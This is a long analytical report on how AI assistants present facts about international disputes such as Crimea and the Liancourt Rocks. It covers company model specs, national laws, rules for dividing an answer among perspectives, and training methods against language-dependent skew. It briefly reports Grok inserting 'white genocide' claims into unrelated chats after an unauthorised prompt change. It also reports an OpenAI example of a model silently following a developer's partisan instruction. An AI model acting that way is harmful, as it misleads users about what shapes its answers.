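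OpenAI rules out false neutrality by telling models to answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. The examples are easy ones, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The same edition tells models to state clearly that genocide is wrong. Few governments dispute that in public, but governments do disagree about whether particular killings were genocide. Turkey, for example, rejects the word for the mass killing of Armenians that began in 1915, while the United States has officially used it since 2021.

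Outside developers may replace the balanced default with a viewpoint of their own. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies without telling the user about the instruction. By the same logic, a state broadcaster could build an app that presents only its government's account of a war. But OpenAI bans some forms of intentional deception in its usage policies, and in ChatGPT itself it does not let outside developers introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

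The October 2026 edition reorganised the document around five values and removed the chapter heading "Seek the truth together", under which these rules had appeared. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two most recent editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with user-level rules still open to explicit override. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

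Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in the new edition. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Someone who asks about the islets in Korean has not asked for South Korea's case, so an answer that leans towards Seoul because of the question's language would go against the rule.

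OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In its own tests, it reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. That score covers everything from safety to the quality of the work, so it is a poor measure of how often a model selects facts fairly.

### An accurate answer that breaks the rules

The October 2025 edition contains one example that comes close to an international dispute. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the pro-democracy protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China still censors discussion of them. OpenAI also gives two answers it considers unacceptable. One is a refusal, and the other describes the square's location, the proclamation of the People's Republic there in 1949, the monuments and the parades, but leaves out the massacre.

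The second answer would do well in many of the tests described earlier because it is calm, states accurate facts about the square's history, and takes no position on 1989. But OpenAI marks it as a violation because it evades the point of the question. This is a rare published example of a developer rejecting an answer for its choice of facts.

But the example is an easy case of curation bias, because the missing fact is the one the user obviously wanted. It doesn't help with the two paragraphs about the Liancourt Rocks, each of which omits several moderately important facts. OpenAI also placed the rule that the example illustrates, that no topic is off limits, at the weakest level, so context alone can override it.

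### What a local version may change

Governments have told OpenAI that they want AI adapted to their countries. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) allows local versions of products the company offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, to change the language or tone but not the "substance or balance of facts presented".

If a law requires OpenAI to remove something, the company must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds. An answer about a war might end with a note that a national law required the removal of casualty figures, though even a vaguer note would alert readers to the gap.

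The policy has three limits:

- It does not bind companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. The Model Spec encourages them to follow the same principles but doesn't require it.
- The October 2025 Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its limits on localization. A law can therefore change the balance of facts, provided that OpenAI discloses the change.
- The promise protects only rules above guideline level. The rule that no topic is off limits was a guideline in that edition, though refusing to discuss a controversial topic also counts as steering under the rule against agendas.

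The policy is also easier to follow in some countries than in others. OpenAI's first pilot, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, incorporates the local curriculum. If OpenAI did the same in Japan and South Korea, it would have to work with a Japanese curriculum that describes the Liancourt Rocks as an inherent part of Japanese territory and a South Korean one that describes them as Korean. An assistant could tell students what their curriculum teaches and then add the other country's case, but a ministry that had asked for a local version might object.

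Differences also arise when nobody has made a local version. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left out the attacks on French candidates only when used in French. Policy Genome ran that test through a service for developers, which OpenAI's promise does not cover. But if ChatGPT makes the same omission, its French users receive a different balance of facts without being told.

### What Anthropic, Google and xAI ask for

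Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms where possible and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults. The closest match to OpenAI's rule on omission is in the honesty section, which forbids Claude to create false impressions, including by selectively emphasizing true statements. Like OpenAI's rule on agendas, this rule concerns what the model attempts to do, so it fits deliberate omissions better than accidental ones.

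Anthropic says on its *Claude's Constitution* page that it wrote the constitution for its mainline Claude models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government customer might therefore use a model with somewhat different rules.

In its public overview of the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for one. It describes these topics as matters that primary or authoritative sources cannot settle. That description works well for a question about the best film of the year, but it is harder to apply to a territorial dispute, where both governments cite primary sources and disagree about which authorities to trust.

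xAI, the company behind Grok, publishes its system prompts, the instructions it places before each conversation. It began doing so in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In prompts from July 2025, xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial, and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

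Of these companies' instructions, xAI's deals most directly with retrieval. A search that followed it would find more than just Japanese pages about the Liancourt Rocks. But the instruction tells Grok to be suspicious of the media in particular, although a foreign ministry has a larger stake in a dispute than most newspapers do. It also leaves Grok to decide who the parties are, so an answer about northern Syria could include the views of four governments and omit those of the Kurds.

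### The companies mostly test American politics

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same subject from opposing political sides, and a model judge compared the two responses in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, according to Fortune (2025), compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

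These scores concern American politics, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested political debates in other countries. A model could score 97% on such a test and still give Japanese and Korean users different accounts of the same history. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that the company was adjusting Claude to meet political demands in the United States.

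OpenAI's October 2025 test has a similar limit. It used about 500 questions in American English on 100 topics. One of its five measures, "asymmetric coverage", is whether an answer presents one side more fully than the other, so the test includes curation, but along the American left-right divide.

Later work from Anthropic comes closer to the subject but does not address it directly. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations to see how the values Claude expresses differ between languages. It placed answers on scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, but a warmer answer in one language may still contain the same facts about a war. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) returned to domestic politics and reported that 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

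The companies could adapt their paired tests to disputes between countries by asking a model to argue Japan's case and then South Korea's. That would show whether the model argues both equally well on request, but not which facts it chooses when a user just asks who owns the islets.

### What governments require

Some governments regulate AI models directly, while others have general laws on speech or maps that an AI company could break.

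| Rule | Who must follow it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites separatism or harms the country's image |
| US executive order on AI purchases (July 2025) | Federal agencies, and through them their suppliers | Buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral |
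| India's Criminal Law Amendment Act (1961, amended 1990) | Anyone | Publish only maps of India that match the official ones, and do not question its frontiers in a way that endangers national security |
| Article 207.3 of Russia's criminal code (2022) | Anyone | Do not spread "knowingly false" information about the armed forces |
| Article 436-2 of Ukraine's criminal code (2022) | Anyone | Do not justify or deny Russia's aggression or its occupation of Ukrainian territory |

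**China** has the most detailed rules for models. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch, and a technical document from 2024 sets out how to test them. A company must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also compile at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

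The second requirement means a Chinese company cannot have its model refuse every political question. The model has to answer many questions about China while staying within the measures, which probably encourages answers that follow official accounts. Studies that count only refusals would miss this effect.

**The United States** set rules in July 2025 for the models that government agencies buy. The order requires these models to put historical accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Suppliers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order mainly targets diversity, equity and inclusion, and it contains no rule about wars or borders. Its requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would still suit an answer about a missile strike given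 on the day of the strike.

**India** regulates maps more strictly than text. Its official maps include all of Kashmir, although Pakistan and China control parts of it. Text explaining who controls which part is much less likely to break the law than a map that draws the lines of control as borders. Google Maps has dealt with this by showing users in India the country's official borders and users elsewhere dotted lines.

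**Russia** began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within days, its media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told news organisations to rely on official Russian sources and ordered several to remove reports that called the operation a war, an attack or an invasion. Article 207.3 allows prison sentences of up to 15 years in the most serious cases. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killings in Bucha.

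Since March 2022, the European Union has banned companies from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping to distribute their content. The original regulation does not mention chatbots, and briefly citing RT is quite different from broadcasting it. But a company whose assistant reproduced RT articles at length for European users could risk breaking the ban.

### Duties that one answer cannot meet

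Governments' rules conflict most clearly over maps. India's official map shows Arunachal Pradesh, a state in its north-east, as Indian, while China's shows almost all of it as Chinese. Chinese regulations require maps published in China to follow the country's official borders. An assistant that drew the same map for both countries would break at least one country's rules, and marking the border with a dotted line would probably break both.

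In text, attributing claims to those who make them can resolve some conflicts. "India governs Arunachal Pradesh, and China claims most of it" reports both positions without endorsing either. Attribution might also satisfy Ukrainian law on Crimea, since reporting that Russia claims the peninsula is different from justifying the claim. It offers less protection in Russia, where an accurate report of what investigators found at Bucha can count as false information about the army.

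In the Tiananmen example, OpenAI's rules conflict with China's. Refusing the question breaks the Model Spec, and the answer the Spec approves would almost certainly break the rules for a public service in China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, which avoids the conflict but leaves users there with domestic assistants or unofficial access. It would find it harder to leave India, one of its largest markets.

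A company that stays in countries with conflicting laws could give each one a version of its model that obeys local law. Each answer might be legal where the user reads it, but people on opposite sides of a border would get different accounts of the same event. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, users would at least see a notice that something was missing. The policy does not cover what the company would do if a government also banned the notice.

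Local versions also require the company to know where the user is, and the user's language is an unreliable sign of that. A Russian speaker in Riga lives under Latvian and EU law, so an assistant that applied Russian restrictions to every question in Russian would censor answers for people those restrictions don't cover. Chinese rules can have a similar effect abroad. The interim measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, but a company that trains its model to comply may release the same model worldwide, and a Brazilian who downloads it could get refusals that no Brazilian law requires.

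## Which rules could a model use to choose perspectives, and where does each fail?

A developer that wants its model to treat disputes consistently needs a rule for how much of an answer to give each party's perspective. Without a rule, the model still divides its answers in some way. In Ülgen's test, for example, Meta's Llama sometimes answered as if it represented the American government.

Crimea is a good case for comparing the rules because the dispute over it is well documented and most governments have voted on it. The Soviet government transferred the peninsula from Russia to Ukraine in 1954, and it stayed part of Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up. In late February 2014, as Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, lost power, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. The local authorities held a referendum on 16 March and reported that 97% had voted to join Russia,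 which annexed the peninsula two days later.

On 27 March the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 68/262, which affirmed Ukraine's borders, called the referendum invalid and asked states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. The vote was 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions and 24 states not voting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes* (2014) summarises the debate. Ukraine's acting foreign minister argued that Russia had seized part of a country whose borders it had promised to respect. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, replied that Crimeans had exercised their right to self-determination, that the 1954 transfer was arbitrary, and that radicals had taken power in Kyiv.

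### How each rule would divide 500 words

Suppose an assistant has 500 words to explain the competing positions on who owns Crimea.

| Rule | Ukraine's case | Russia's case | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for the two governments | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Evidence (a judgement) | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Number of states, counting abstentions | 296 | 32 | 172 |
| Number of states, ignoring abstentions | 450 | 50 | 0 |
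| Population of those states, counting abstentions | 175 | 23 | 302 |
| Population of those states, ignoring abstentions | 443 | 57 | 0 |
| Population of Ukraine and Russia only | 119 | 381 | 0 |
| International law and courts (a judgement) | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| View usual in the user's country, for a user in Ukraine | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| View usual in the user's country, for a user in Russia | 0 | 500 | 0 |
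| Equal space for the governments and three affected groups | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Depending on the rule, Ukraine's case gets anywhere from none of the answer to all of it. Two of the rows are judgements because their rules don't produce a number, and another careful editor could judge them differently.

### Equal space or space by evidence

A rule that gives both governments equal space is easy to check, and neither can complain that a foreign company has judged its case. But it also lets a government fill half of an answer by denying what happened. In early March 2014, Vladimir Putin said that the armed men in Crimea were local self-defence forces. In April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there. An answer that gave his denial half the space would have created false balance.

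Equal space could reasonably be limited to questions on which both sides have a serious case, but the model would then need another rule to identify those questions. The number of parties can also be unclear. The disputed territories that Li and colleagues collected have 2.31 claimants on average, so some have three or more. If two of three claimants make much the same argument against the third, equal space gives their argument two-thirds of the answer.

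Giving each perspective space in proportion to its evidence avoids rewarding denials, since repeating a false claim doesn't make it better supported. It also gives Russian and Ukrainian users the same answer. The main objection is that evidence settles only part of the dispute. It can establish that Russian soldiers controlled Crimea before the referendum, but not whether a population's wish to secede should outweigh a state's borders. The model or its developer may also weigh the evidence badly. Showing the sources helps with this problem because readers can check the factual claims, but it doesn't help with the question of secession.

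### Counting states and counting people

The best argument for counting states is that borders depend heavily on whether other governments recognise them, and a UN vote publicly records what those governments were willing to support. But this rule gives each of the 169 recorded votes the same space in an answer, about three words, so Monaco's 38,000 people count for as much as Indonesia's 254 million.

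Weighting the votes by population seems to correct this. The UN General Assembly's *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014) lists how each state voted, and the United Nations published population estimates for the middle of that year. Combining them gives the following shares, leaving out the states that did not vote:

| What is counted | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 59% | 6.5% | 34% |
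| People | 35% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| People, without China and India | 57% | 7% | 36% |

A clear majority of states voted for the resolution, but they contained only about a third of the people. Nearly all of the difference comes from China and India, which both abstained and together had 38% of the population counted. If abstentions are ignored, counting states and counting people give almost the same result, because the states in favour made up 90% of those voting and contained 89% of their people.

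The population figures are also less democratic than they look, because they count each government's decision as the view of everyone it governs. If China and India had both voted for the resolution, 73% of people would count as supporting it. If both had voted against it, 43% would count as opposed and 35% as in favour. Neither government polled its citizens before deciding how to vote.

Opinion polls would measure what people think better than population figures do. However, few disputes have comparable polls in many countries, and people in Russia are less likely to answer honestly about Crimea because publicly calling for its return to Ukraine is a crime there. Counting only the people of Russia and Ukraine would be worse, because Russia's larger population would give its case three-quarters of the space. Even the population table reflects a position on the dispute, because the UN includes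 Crimea's residents in Ukraine's total.

### Why an abstention is not a perspective

Under the population rule, the largest share of the answer, 302 words, belongs to states that abstained. It's hard to say what an assistant should write there, because those states abstained for different reasons:

- Uruguay agreed with several of the resolution's provisions and called territorial integrity an essential principle.
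- Botswana opposed breaking up sovereign states but wanted to leave room for diplomacy.
- Argentina had voted for a similar text in the Security Council that month, but thought that this one would not help to settle the dispute.
- China said it respected every country's territorial integrity and objected to holding a vote at all.
- El Salvador complained that the text did nothing to resolve the causes of the crisis.

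If words were allotted by population, India would get 93 of the 302, but the United Nations summary of the debate contains no speech by India. An assistant that filled those words with "India's neutral view" would be making that view up. Dividing the abstainers' words between Ukraine and Russia would be just as arbitrary, because several abstainers had backed the principle Ukraine relied on.

Votes for and against can mislead too. Nigeria voted for the resolution but said it was not taking sides. Bolivia voted against it to protest the major powers' double standards, and took no position on the referendum.

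Some governments may also have voted under pressure. In a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, diplomats said Russia had threatened Moldova, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and several African countries. The threats were vague, but the diplomats thought they could mean expelling migrant workers or cutting off gas. Russia denied threatening anyone and accused Western countries of blackmail. Moldova voted for the resolution anyway, while Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did not vote. The vote total is also open to interpretation. American and European delegations said it showed that Russia was isolated, while Churkin, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia accuses West of 'shameless blackmail' in UN vote on Ukraine*, said it showed the opposite.

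The space each side gets also depends on which resolution the model uses. A 2018 resolution on Russia's military build-up in Crimea passed by 66 votes to 19, with 72 abstentions. Using that vote would cut the space for Ukraine's case from 296 words to 210, although nothing suggests that dozens of governments had come to accept the annexation.

The best defense of counting is that a model can report the vote as a fact in its answer, even though the count is a poor formula for dividing up the rest. A reader can learn a good deal about how other governments responded from 15 words: "The General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions."

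### International law and courts

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the United Nations, whose Charter forbids the use of force against another state's territory. A model that relies on international law can therefore judge both governments by a rule they have accepted. Ukraine's minister made this point in the General Assembly debate by reading out a defence of territorial integrity, then revealing that it came from a Russian government statement to the same session.

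But legal institutions often can't rule, especially against a powerful state. On 15 March 2014, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members supported a draft urging countries not to recognise Crimea's referendum. Russia vetoed it and China abstained, according to *UN Security Council action on Crimea referendum blocked* (2014). The General Assembly's resolution passed but is not binding. Courts have mostly considered narrower questions. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Russia had violated human rights in Crimea on a large scale, but in an earlier decision in the same case it had declined to rule on whether the annexation was lawful.

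Critics also object that powerful states invoke the law selectively. Cuba and Nicaragua accused Western governments of double standards during the debate. The complaint about those governments is fair, but a model can respond by applying the same legal standard to every state. If it tells users that Russia's annexation of Crimea has no legal effect, it should tell them just as plainly that the Security Council declared Israel's extension of its law to the Golan Heights void in 1981. GPT-4 failed this check in the BorderLines test, where the language of the question changed its answer on Crimea but not on the Golan.

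The law also answers only legal questions. It can say whether a referendum changed a border, but not whether most Crimeans wanted it to.

### The people most affected

Opposing governments can both leave out the same people. The Crimean Tatars, a Muslim people whom Stalin deported from Crimea in 1944, made up about 12% of its population in Ukraine's 2001 census. Like the Kurds, they have no state, so an answer that quoted only Kyiv and Moscow could omit them. In the UN debate, Turkey's representative asked for their security and rights to be protected.

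But it's hard to know what the people most affected think. They disagree with one another and may be unable to speak freely. Many Russian-speaking Crimeans welcomed the annexation, but the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' main representative body, called for a boycott of the referendum. Russia later banned the Mejlis as extremist. Iceland's representative pointed out that Russia controlled the region during the vote, so the official result of 97% in favor is weak evidence of how many people wanted to join Russia.

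The 500-word split in the table gives 100 words each to residents who favoured joining Russia, residents who wanted to stay in Ukraine, and the Crimean Tatars. These groups overlap, and dividing them differently would change every share. The rule works better as a minimum, where an answer should mention each main group at least briefly, say who is speaking for it, and tell the reader if its members risk punishment for disagreeing.

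### The user's country, and what online maps already do

Map companies have adapted their maps to the user's location for years. *MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) collected the maps that Google and Bing prepared for 250 countries and territories and looked for differences in the borders. Google showed users in Russia a solid border between Crimea and Ukraine, users in Ukraine no border, and everyone else a dashed one. It also labelled the Persian Gulf "Arabian Gulf" in the versions for 13 countries.

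Apple gave in to pressure from the Russian government in 2019 (Newcomb, 2019, *Apple Now Recognizes Crimea as Part of Russia in Its Apps*). Its apps showed Crimea as part of Russia to users in Russia and as part of no country to users elsewhere. Search engines may also adapt to location. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) had automated users from Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Brazil search for material on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and found that the results were tailored to the user.

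There is a serious case for this practice. A company that publishes the wrong border in China or India can break the law and put its local staff at risk. Local information can also be more useful. Students in Moscow and Kyiv, for example, may each need to know what their own country's textbooks say about Crimea. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steering.

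The case against matching the perspective to the user's country is that people on opposite sides of a dispute lose a shared account to argue about. Soeller and colleagues found no notice on Google's maps telling users that other versions existed, and Google gave ordinary users no way to choose one. China's territory covered about 21% more pixels on Google's map for mainland China than on its maps for other places, mostly because of China's claims in the South China Sea.

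Choosing perspectives by the user's location also favours governments with large markets. Five of the seven personalised borders that Soeller and colleagues found involved economically powerful countries such as China, India and Russia. A stateless people has no national version of the map. The rule also doesn't determine what to show a user whose government has no clear position, such as an Indian asking about Crimea.

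Maps are a limited precedent for text because a mapmaker has to draw some border, even a dashed one, while a writer can explain who controls a place, who claims it and how other states regard it. Google Earth did this for Arunachal Pradesh in a box with 17 lines of text about its status. Publishers that print one map for everyone disagree about which border to draw. After Russia annexed Crimea, National Geographic shaded it differently from both Russia and Ukraine, while Rand McNally kept it in Ukraine (KPBS, 2014).

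An assistant can therefore serve local needs by adding information, such as what the local curriculum teaches, without replacing the shared account. OpenAI's promise that localization will not change the balance of facts follows the same principle. The legal argument is harder to answer, because some governments prohibit the shared account itself.

### Four layers of one dispute

Much of the difficulty comes from applying one rule to a dispute that contains several kinds of question, each suited to a different rule. "Is Crimea Russian?" could be about who controls it, who legally owns it, how Russia came to hold it, or who ought to have it.

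| Layer | A question about Crimea | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Did Russian soldiers control Crimea before the referendum? | Evidence |
| Who is responsible | Did Moscow's decisions or the change of power in Kyiv cause the crisis? | Evidence for each action, and attributed arguments for the blame |
| What the law says | Did the referendum change Crimea's legal status? | Treaties, court rulings and recognition by other states |
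| What should be done | Should a peace agreement return Crimea to Ukraine? | Similar space for each serious proposal, including those of the people affected |

Equal space does the most harm in the first layer, where it can give a false denial half of the answer. It is much more reasonable in the last layer, because people who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether to give up territory for peace. Evidence is still relevant there, such as whether earlier agreements held, but it can't determine how much risk Ukrainians should accept.

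Responsibility is the hardest layer because it combines facts with judgements. Records can show who ordered troops into Crimea. Whether Western support for Yanukovych's opponents makes Western governments partly responsible depends on how much weight someone gives to provocation. An assistant should attribute that judgement to those who make it.

Separating the layers also prevents a model from using a conclusion about one layer to settle another. Russia's control of Crimea doesn't prove that Russia owns it, and the illegality of the annexation doesn't prove that every Crimean opposed it.

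### What research on pluralism adds

The rules so far come mostly from diplomacy and journalism. AI researchers have considered a similar problem under the name of pluralistic alignment, which means building models that can serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions of it:

- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
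- A **steerable** model gives answers that faithfully reflect a particular perspective when asked to.
- A **distributional** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but would be a bad default for news. If a model answered in proportion to the yes and no votes on resolution 68/262, it would tell about one user in ten that Crimea was Russian and the rest that it was Ukrainian, so each user would see only one side. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, but they offer no answer.

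Steering works well when a user asks for Russia's case, for instance to prepare for a debate. It becomes a problem when the model infers the perspective from the user's language or location.

Overton pluralism comes closest to what a reader of news needs. Developers can also train for it directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did with a single small model. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified or if nearly everyone accepts it. It is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.

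The second route has the same weakness as OpenAI's standard of acceptance, because it can admit a false account that is popular. Sorensen and colleagues allow for additional restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. On questions of fact, a model should go further and exclude any account that strong evidence contradicts, however many people believe it.

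*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no rule can be perfectly neutral, because the midpoint between two positions is itself a position and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. An assistant that said only that Crimea was "disputed", for example, would help Russia, which already holds it. The paper concludes that developers should aim for approximations of neutrality and be open about the drawbacks of each.

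When asked a single question, a model can refuse to answer, give related information that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's views, or publish a description of its leanings. Many models with different biases can also coexist, so that users can compare them.

Treating every user alike, which Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, conflicts with mirroring the user, which they call reflective neutrality. Mirroring gives users more control and may suit a request for help with a speech. For questions about a war, it would repeat the problem with personalised maps. Relying on many models is also a weak safeguard, because most people won't ask several assistants the same question.

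Fisher and colleagues tested how several models answered American political questions. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions of political opinion, as the researchers wanted. On questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still presented several views 68.8% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checks agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a model can easily learn to present several sides and then do so on the wrong questions. Separating the layers is meant to prevent this error.

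### The default these arguments best support

No single rule works for the whole of an answer about Crimea. A combination, with each rule confined to the layer it suits, does considerably better:

1. Identify which layer the user is asking about, and answer that first.
2. State well-supported facts directly, and mention a government's denial without giving it equal space.
3. Give the legal position, how authoritative it is, and the main argument against it.
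4. Attribute claims about blame and proposals for the future to those who make them, with the best argument for each.
5. Include the main groups of people affected, even if no government speaks for them.
6. Keep the substance the same for every user, and label anything added or removed for a particular country.

With 500 words on Crimea, an assistant might spend 150 on events, 100 on responsibility, 150 on the law and 100 on what should happen next. If it divided responsibility equally, gave Ukraine's case 110 of the legal words, and split the last part 30–30–40 between Ukraine, Russia and the people affected, Ukraine's case would get 190 words and Russia's 120. Those numbers are judgements, but a reader can see where each one comes from and dispute it. A shorter answer might read:

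> Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, but most governments do not recognise it as Russian. Russian soldiers took control in late February of that year. The local authorities then held a referendum and reported a 97% vote for joining Russia, and Russia annexed the peninsula. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, in a resolution that is not legally binding. Ukraine says that Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia says that Crimeans exercised their right to self-determination after an illegal seizure of power in Kyiv. Many Russian-speaking residents welcomed the annexation. The Crimean Tatars' main representative body opposed it, and Russia has since banned that body.

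Sorting claims into facts, law and opinion still involves some of the same judgements it was supposed to make easier. Russia's government, for example, would dispute the word "annexed", because it describes the event as a reunification that Crimeans chose. The procedure also sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be before a model states something as a fact, which matters most in the first days of a war.

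A rule that relies on international law favours existing states and borders. This supports Ukraine's position on Crimea, but it puts a people seeking independence at a disadvantage, because international law is made by states, which have good reason to discourage secession. Including that people's perspective in the answer reduces this bias but does not remove it.

National laws conflict, so an answer given to everyone will be illegal somewhere, and a user in Russia may still not receive the answer that a user in Ukraine does.

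## What reduces national skew in the answers, and at what cost?

A developer that wants its model to give every user the same balanced account of Crimea can change the training text, the post-training, the pages that a search supplies or the instructions that the model reads with each question. Researchers have tried all of these, though mostly on small or older models.

### Changing the training text

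The most direct remedy is to delete a government's text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. So it used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

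Filtering by topic can catch propaganda on sites that no blocklist includes, which is useful because most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was on ordinary websites. But it deletes every side's account of the topic. The filter would probably remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on Bucha along with the Kremlin's version, and the model would then have less to draw on when a user asked what Russians who oppose the war think. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so we can't tell from their results whether the filter changed its answers about Ukraine.

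Deleting state media from training data removes a larger share of the text in small languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. More than half of those pages came from outlets under government editorial control, so removing these outlets would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur text.

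State media accounted for only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking the programs that collect training text, which mostly removed independent outlets. A developer could reverse some of that by paying for the missing articles, without deleting anything.

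A developer can also label text instead of removing it. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles that each began with a web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Their largest model adapted its choice to the country in 24.1% of paired questions, compared with 21.4% for one trained on the same articles without labels. The gain is small, and the questions were about local facts rather than disputes. Labels might help a model learn who makes which claim, but they could also make it easier to give each country's users their own government's version.

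Changing the pretraining text helps only if the skew starts there, and the evidence on that conflicts. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political stance of training text with that of the resulting models, and found a correlation of 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after its first stage. That study covered left-right politics in one family of models. In Bladon and Bent's experiment on disputes between countries, most of the national lean appeared only after post-training. The lean also depended on which countries were in dispute. Qwen favoured China over Japan at odds of about 80 to 1, but over Indonesia at only about 2 to 1. A developer that changed its pretraining text would therefore still have to test the finished model on more than one pair of countries.

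### Training for the same answer in every language

Post-training can also teach a model to give matching answers across languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method that needs no correct answers, only translated questions and candidate answers. For each question, it moves the model towards a mixture of what it already answers in two languages:

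> new probability in language A ∝ old probability in A × (old probability in B)^β

The symbol ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly language B influences language A, and each language has its own β.

Suppose a model has to name one owner of the Liancourt Rocks. In English it gives Japan a probability of 60% and South Korea 40%. In Korean it gives Japan 30% and South Korea 70%. With perfect translation, the formula would produce these results:

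| Setting | Probability of "Japan" in English | Probability of "Japan" in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% |
| Equal influence (β = 1 for both) | 39% | 39% |
| English as the anchor (β = 0.1 for English, 10 for Korean) | 58% | 96% |

When the two languages have equal influence, the answers in both end up favouring South Korea, because the model's confidence was higher in Korean. With English as the anchor, the Korean answer reverses to match the English one, which barely changes. Both settings make the answers favour the same country without using any evidence about the islets.

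Liu and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, where anchoring to English makes sense because the models are usually more accurate in English. When they paired English with Swahili and anchored to English, training changed 18.7% of the English answers and 54.2% of the Swahili ones. Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady. When the two languages had equal influence, English accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

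On a contested event, there is no such reason to treat the English answer as better. A model anchored to English would give Korean and Japanese users whatever account is usual in English, and comparing its answers across languages would no longer reveal the skew. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures.

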